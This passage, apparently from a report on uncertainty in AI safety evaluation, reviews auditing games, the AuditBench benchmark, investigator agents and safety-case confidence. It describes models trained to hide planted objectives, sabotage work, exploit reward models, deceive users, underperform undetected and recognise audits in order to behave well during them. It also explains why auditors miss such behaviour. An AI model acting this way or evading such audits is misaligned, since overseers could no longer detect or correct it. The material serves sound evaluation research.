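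Running the whole pipeline on a model with a planted property can reveal errors that checks on single stages miss. In the earlier example of related models that share a blind spot for subtle deception, checking the judge on the test transcripts would find nothing wrong, even though the pipeline estimates a deception rate of 9.3% when the rate in deployment is 15.5%. The laboratory could discover the error by training a version of its model to deceive users in 15.5% of ordinary conversations, with half of the deceptions subtle, and running the whole pipeline on it. But if the model that writes the scenarios also wrote the training examples, the planted model would rarely deceive subtly either, and the test would miss the error.

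*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic on five versions of an internal Claude model. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on all five. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries for single transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Checking only the transcript labels would have missed this failure.

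The choice of clean models also affected the result. The two clean models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that comparison would not have revealed the fault in the agent's reports.

### Auditing games and auditing agents

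Researchers call a blind test of this kind an auditing game. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with human teams. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. They found that it also exploited flaws it was never trained to exploit, which suggests a general aim rather than separate habits. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

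Automated auditors can repeat the test as often as needed. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent that could chat with it, inspect its activations and search its training data. A single investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Investigators tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

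If the runs were independent and one success were enough, the success rate would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. A pooled rate of 42% from more than four runs would mean either that the investigators tend to fail for the same reasons or that the combining agent doesn't always recognise the right answer. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the single-run and pooled rates may both be too high for an unfamiliar model.

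Of two other agents, one built tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched broadly for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a human still had to review many transcripts.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of test models, covering 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a trigger. The team combined two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, so each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models.

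For half of the models, the team planted the behaviour with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it and half of which were ordinary. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour. They then told the trained model in its instructions that it was PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this point, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%.

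A model that confesses its behaviour is a poor substitute for one that hides it, so the team rewrote the confessions as innocent replies. They trained half of the models to imitate these replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the other half, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. In the first release, KTO reduced confession rates to 1% or 2%.

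To check that each behaviour had been planted, the team had a language model write 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and a classifier scored the responses. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. A later scan found that many KTO models also added an invented user message to the end of their answers. A mistake in about 11% of the KTO training pairs had caused this. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. The success rates below come from the rerun.

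The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), it must make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A classifier counts the investigation as a success if any of the ten is right. The team ran 16 investigations per model with each of 13 tool configurations.

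Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model. Prefilling lets the investigator choose the first words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a text outside any chat. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results together. White-box tools read or alter the model's activations. The investigator can also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent that tests the model in a standard set of scenarios.

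| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but in 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. With scaffolded text completion, they found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. Their overall rate with this tool was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on conversation-trained models, since the four groups of models are equally large. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest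 group but lowered it by more than three points on KTO models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

A pipeline's detection rate therefore depends on which models it is applied to, just as a judge's error rates do. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method produces models closest to future ones in how hard they are to audit.

The scoring is also generous, because even a successful run will usually include some wrong predictions among its ten. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. An investigator that must name ten hidden behaviours would name ten for a clean model too. Claude models both wrote the training data and carried out the investigations, so the benchmark may miss blind spots that they share.

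### The tool-to-agent gap

The team also tested the tools without an investigator by having a classifier check whether the tools' raw output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test failed to improve the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators often fail to use a good tool. They never tried unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Investigators given the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models.

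Noisy output also distracts investigators. Models steered towards honesty often confess to misbehaviour they don't engage in, and investigators then follow the false lead. With Petri's summaries, investigators identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Investigators with the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as those with chat alone.

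Finding evidence is easier than interpreting it. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A white-box tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These reasons correspond to separate factors in the probability that an investigator finds the behaviour through a tool:

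P(found through tool) = P(used) × P(evidence | used) × P(right conclusion | evidence).

Testing the tool alone measures only how often it reveals good evidence. Suppose a tool does so 90% of the time, but investigators use it in a third of runs and interpret the evidence correctly half the time. They will then find the behaviour through the tool in 15% of runs. Scaffolding helps mainly by increasing how often investigators use the tool, since they no longer have to write good inputs themselves.

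The investigator can also find the behaviour through chat. If chat alone succeeds in 35% of runs and the two routes are independent, the combined rate should be 1 − 0.85 × 0.65, or 45%. But if the tool takes up so much of the investigator's effort that chat succeeds in only 20% of runs, the combined rate is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, which is below the 35% from chat alone. An end-to-end test includes this loss, but combining separately measured accuracies can't predict it, because chat's 35% success rate was measured without the tool.

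### Newer auditing tools

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a new model describe its own learned behaviour. AuditBench investigators with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested alongside it. In the revised AuditBench results, the benchmark's own best tool reached 58.0%, so the lead may be very small. The add-on described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), which suggests that investigators still fail to use much of the evidence.

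The add-on also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform, taken from an earlier game in which ten detection methods had failed. Some form of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other models with planted behaviours. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so one such answer would raise a 5% prior probability of deliberate underperformance to only 10%. In a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the goal behind them.

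Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that when this add-on misses a behaviour, it consistently reports wrong ones instead. Their version, which also uses the model's fine-tuning data, detected all seven behaviours they planted and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

Another new tool translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave it to agents investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' game. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. According to *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool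 and less than 3% without it. If those figures are right, the tool helps a lot, but the agents still fail at least 85% of the time. The translations can also include false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions.

### The effective number of planted cases

Suppose a pipeline finds the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models. If the results are independent, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on its miss rate. But there are only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. If a pipeline that finds a behaviour such as flattery in one model always finds it in the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 19%.

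The effective number of cases is probably between 14 and 56. If the results for two models with the same behaviour have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is 56/(1 + 3ρ). This is the same formula as for a panel of judges, with four models per behaviour in place of M judges.

| Correlation within a behaviour | Effective number of cases | Approximate upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
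| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 13% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

A pipeline that never misses provides no data for estimating ρ, but AuditBench's other results suggest that behaviours differ greatly in difficulty. With chat alone, investigators identified the concern for animal welfare in 94% of 64 runs. If every run had the average 35.5% chance of success, that result would be almost ten standard errors above the expected rate. The cautious choice is therefore to count behaviours rather than runs. Treating all 896 runs in one tool configuration (16 for each model) as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, which is far too optimistic.

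If behaviours are the independent cases, an evaluator would need to test 59 different behaviours without a miss to reduce the bound to 5%, and about 300 to reduce it to 1%. Training more models with the same 14 behaviours would show whether the result holds for other training methods, but it could not reduce the bound below 19% if ρ is 1.

Testing only a few clean models also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the human auditor caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models. Those counts alone are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. They leave out the auditor's estimates of the chance that each model was a saboteur, which were above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Even a test of 59 clean models with no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that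 rate, if one model in 20 had the property and the pipeline caught every such model, about half of the flagged models would be clean.

### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

All these bounds assume that the planted properties are representative of those the pipeline will be used to estimate in practice. Planted properties may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A property that arises during ordinary training may be spread more widely across those representations.

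Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours, either after training the add-on or in the base model beforehand. Models described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when it was planted after the add-on's training, but in only 8% to 10% when it was present throughout. Properties that a model already had before fine-tuning may be similarly hard to find, though two behaviours are very little evidence.

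Planted properties could also be harder to find, because researchers often train models to conceal them, which may not be true of accidental habits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations and found that it seemed to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English. Anthropic's broad red-teaming agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. These cases show that auditing tools can find natural properties, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other properties the tools missed.

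The way researchers plant a property also affects the test result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published models that followed hidden rules for decisions such as when to buy a car. The published versions had lost some of their general ability, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, one white-box tool became better at revealing its rule. The damage from the original training had probably made the rules harder to find.

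A second experiment gave less consistent results. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. A white-box tool found more evidence of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less evidence of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These are just correlations, and the 163 models cover only three biases, but the results suggest that no single factor can convert a detection rate for planted properties into one for natural properties.

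Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then averaging the trained model's weights with the original model's. In one model with the age bias, keeping 80% of the weight change from training left the bias about as strong as it was before averaging and brought the model's other behaviour closer to the original's.

More realistic training does not by itself make a planted model recognise tests. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs were not trained to evade the audit, and the researchers warn that a model able to recognise an audit could behave well throughout it. If the laboratory's planted models deceive equally often in tests and in ordinary use, its pipeline could find every one of them and still miss a model that deceives only in ordinary use. To test for this, the laboratory would also have to plant models that behave differently when tested.

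## Reporting the result and deciding what it supports

Someone who sees only the laboratory's latest range, 4% to 31%, can't tell which stages make it so wide or whether more work would narrow it. An uncertainty budget gives this information in a table with one row for each stage, or several if a stage has several sources of error.

| Stage | Estimand | Error | Basis for the error | Would more data reduce it? | Result so far |
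|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and statistical modelling | Share of test conversations that this judge would flag | Standard error of 1.0 point | Formula for a share of 1,000 | Yes, more scenarios | 12%, with a 95% interval of 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Labelling: the judge's mistakes | Share of test conversations in which the model deceives the user | Standard error rises to 2.4 points | 300 human-labelled transcripts | Yes, mainly more labelled honest transcripts | 9.3%, with a 95% interval of 4.7% to 14.0% |
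| Labelling: choice of judge and wording | The same | A further standard error of 2.0 points | Pilot with several judges and wordings | Only more judges and wordings | 9.3%, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 15.4% |
| Extrapolation: test recognition | Share of real conversations in which the model deceives the user | Multiplies the rate by 1.25 to 2 | Assumption that the model recognises 20% to 50% of tests and never deceives in those | No, but better measures of recognition would | Range of 4% to 31% |
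| Extrapolation: mix of scenarios | The same | Not estimated | None | Only data from real use | No range |
| Interpretation | Whether the model aims to mislead users | Not a number | Stated assumptions about the model's aims | Hardly | A conditional claim |

The two rows without a figure belong in the table because readers would otherwise assume those errors are zero. The first row depends on the assumption that the 1,000 scenarios are independent.

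The first three results are statistical intervals, so an evaluator can test their coverage. The range of 4% to 31% has no stated coverage because its limits come from two different assumptions, and its midpoint, 17.5%, is not a best estimate. The laboratory should therefore report the estimate for the test scenarios, 9.3% with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 15.4%, separately from the range for ordinary use, which is 4% to 31% if the stated assumption about test recognition holds.

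The estimate can improve even as its range widens from row to row. The uncorrected 12% has a small standard error but a bias of about 2.7 points, so its typical error is about 2.9 points, compared with 2.4 after the correction. This gain is modest, and Fiedler cites work in epidemiology showing that the correction can make the typical error larger.

### Finding the stage that matters most

The simplest way to compare sources of error is to treat one input at a time as exactly known and recalculate the standard error. The laboratory's rate on the test scenarios has a standard error of 3.1 points when all sources of error are included.

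| Source of error | Share of the variance | Standard error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge and wording | 42% | 2.4 points |
| The judge's specificity | 36% | 2.5 points |
| Sampling of the 1,000 scenarios | 20% | 2.8 points |
| The judge's sensitivity | 3% | 3.1 points |

Even an unlimited number of scenarios would only lower the standard error from 3.1 to 2.8 points.

The shares in the table are variance-based sensitivity indices. For a result Y and an input X, the index is

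S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y).

To calculate the first-order index of an input X by simulation, an evaluator fixes X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, repeats this for many values of X, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. Here the formula for Y is nearly linear, so each index is one squared term in the law of propagation divided by the total. If inputs interact, the first-order indices add up to less than 1. An input's total-effect index includes its own share of the variance plus the share from all the interactions that involve it.

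Indices can mislead when an input has no real distribution. Suppose one input is the share of tests that the model recognises, and the laboratory treats all values from 0.2 to 0.5 as equally likely. Test recognition then accounts for 14% of the variance in the deployment rate. If the laboratory widens the range to 0 to 0.8, the index rises to 63%, and the total-effect index to 70%. The data are the same in both cases, so the index mostly measures how wide a range the laboratory chose. For such inputs, it is better to show the result at each end of the range.

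### Where the next label should go

An index shows how much an error contributes, but not how cheaply it can be reduced. The laboratory could compare some practical options.

| Next step | New human labels | Standard error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Run 3,000 more scenarios | 0 | 2.9 points |
| Label 200 more honest transcripts | 200 | 2.8 points |
| Average over three combinations of judge and wording | 0 | 2.6 points |
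| Audit 300 randomly selected transcripts | 300 | 1.2 points |

The audit is by far the best option because it replaces three of the four sources of error with a smaller one, though mistakes in the human labels would remain. Averaging over three combinations needs no new labels, so it makes sense when human time is short. The figure of 2.6 assumes that the combinations differ independently.

If the audit also gave an estimate of 9.3%, its interval would be about 7%–12%. Under the laboratory's assumption about recognition, the range for ordinary use would narrow from 4%–31% to about 9%–24%. Better measures of recognition would narrow the range further, but they may not be needed for the decision.

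### Deciding at a limit of 5%

Suppose a rule allows the laboratory to release the model only if it deceives users in at most 5% of real conversations. The sampling-only interval, 10.0% to 14.0%, lies entirely above this limit, so the model appears to exceed it. But all the later results include 5%, so they don't show whether the model complies.

The judge-corrected interval starts at 4.7%, so it only narrowly includes the 5% limit. An evaluator who tested only for an excess would calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 5.4%, and would conclude that the model exceeds the limit. Adding the variation between judges and wordings lowers this bound to 4.2%, so the evaluator could no longer conclude this. The evaluator should choose the test and the sources of error to include before seeing the data, because either choice can change the conclusion.

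When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The laboratory can release the model if a regulator has to show that the model exceeds the limit, but not if the laboratory has to show that the model complies.

The burden of proof also affects how much effort a developer has reason to put into the evaluation. Suppose the true rate on the tests is 9.3%, and ignore test recognition. With the usual two-sided interval, an evaluation with a standard error of 3.1 points would show an excess only about 29% of the time. With the audit's standard error of 1.2 points, it would do so about 94% of the time. A developer with a deceptive model therefore benefits from an imprecise evaluation if the regulator has to prove an excess. Putting the burden on the developer removes that advantage, but it can keep a safe model off the market for lack of data.

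Proving compliance would require an upper limit below 2.5% on the rate of deception in the tests, if the model may recognise up to half of them. People would need to label about 120 random transcripts and find no deception, or about 190 and find one case.

The laboratory could instead compare expected losses. With no other information about the rate, the estimate of 9.3% with a standard error of 3.1 points would imply a probability of about 92% that the rate exceeds 5%. Releasing the model would then be better only if the loss from holding back a compliant model were more than 11 times the loss from releasing one that exceeds the limit. This method uses more of the evidence than a yes-or-no test does, but someone has to estimate both losses.

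### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels and the safeguards that each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

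OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. In effect, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold.

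OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Its experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without guidance. In the browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

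A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, so OpenAI didn't need to estimate a rate for these two targets. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the testers applied different standards of hardening. The designation thus depends partly on what "many" and "hardened" mean, and a statistical interval can't capture that uncertainty. The designation was still reasonable, because wrongly treating a model as Critical does less harm than wrongly treating it as safe. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including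 work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The system card quantifies some of the smaller uncertainties. It gives 95% intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to make the model give harmful help. It reports several cyber results as counts without intervals, such as 10 successes on 22 targets in an internal test, for which the 95% interval would be about 27% to 65%. OpenAI states its overall conclusion in words, as a belief that Astra meets the threshold.

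Thresholds can also be uncertain. For three new biology tests, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. On one of these tests, which asks how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Another biology threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. There is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 score below the true 80th percentile. When a decision depends on comparing a score with a threshold, the error budget needs a row for the threshold's uncertainty.

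Astra's scores below the biology thresholds are weaker evidence than its successes in cybersecurity, because a score is only a lower bound on capability. OpenAI also tested what it describes as a helpful-only version of the model, which addresses refusals as a cause of low scores but not deliberate failure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can underperform in evaluations without being detected when instructed to. This makes the low biology scores less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperformed deliberately in those tests.

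OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on Astra's true rate. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

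Anthropic has made some of its judgements by comparison with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall may still be more capable in one dangerous area.

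Anthropic summarised the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". One reader might take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and they could reach opposite decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides its main claim into subclaims until evidence directly supports each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how to calculate confidence in the whole argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

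The claim in that part is that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims, to which Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative probabilities: monitoring detects the attack within a day (0.6), staff update the safety case within five days (0.9), and the company then shuts the system down within a day (0.8). Four side-claims, which explain why the evidence and the subclaims are sufficient, are also uncertain.

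Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining the seven probabilities. The product rule multiplies them. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, which are 1 minus each probability, and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇).

Multiplying the seven components' probabilities gives about 0.2. The doubts add up to more than 1, so subtracting them from 1 gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. To reach 95% confidence in this one part of the argument, each component would need a probability of about 99.3% under either rule.

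Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the failures are related. Without any assumption about dependence, the confidence in the example is between 0 and 0.6, the probability of the least likely component.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that absolute figures are reliable and recommend the method mainly for less critical systems. This is partly because the probabilities for evidence and assumptions are subjective, and partly because both rules are conservative, so a more thorough argument with more claims tends to score lower. They allow manual adjustments to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as ad hoc.

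A lower score is fair if a new claim states an assumption that the argument needed all along, because the earlier score was too high. But splitting an argument more finely can also lower the score for no good reason, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

Barrett and colleagues still think developers can use the numbers to decide which doubts to investigate first, compare arguments and judge when further work is no longer worthwhile. They also suggest having language models estimate the probabilities in place of experts, to make the estimates reproducible. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models make the same errors.

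Confidence can rise when separate arguments support the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and either one is enough to support the claim, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the confidence they provide can't exceed 95%.

The numbers seem most useful for ranking doubts and least useful as a final probability of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that someone who needs to justify a figure should make it part of the claim. On the test scenarios, the laboratory could be only about 8% confident that its model deceives users in fewer than 5% of conversations. Confidence in any safety case that required that claim would be no higher, however strong the rest of the argument. With the same data, the laboratory could be 97.5% confident that the rate is below 15.4%, but it would then have to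 argue that a rate of up to 15.4% is acceptable.
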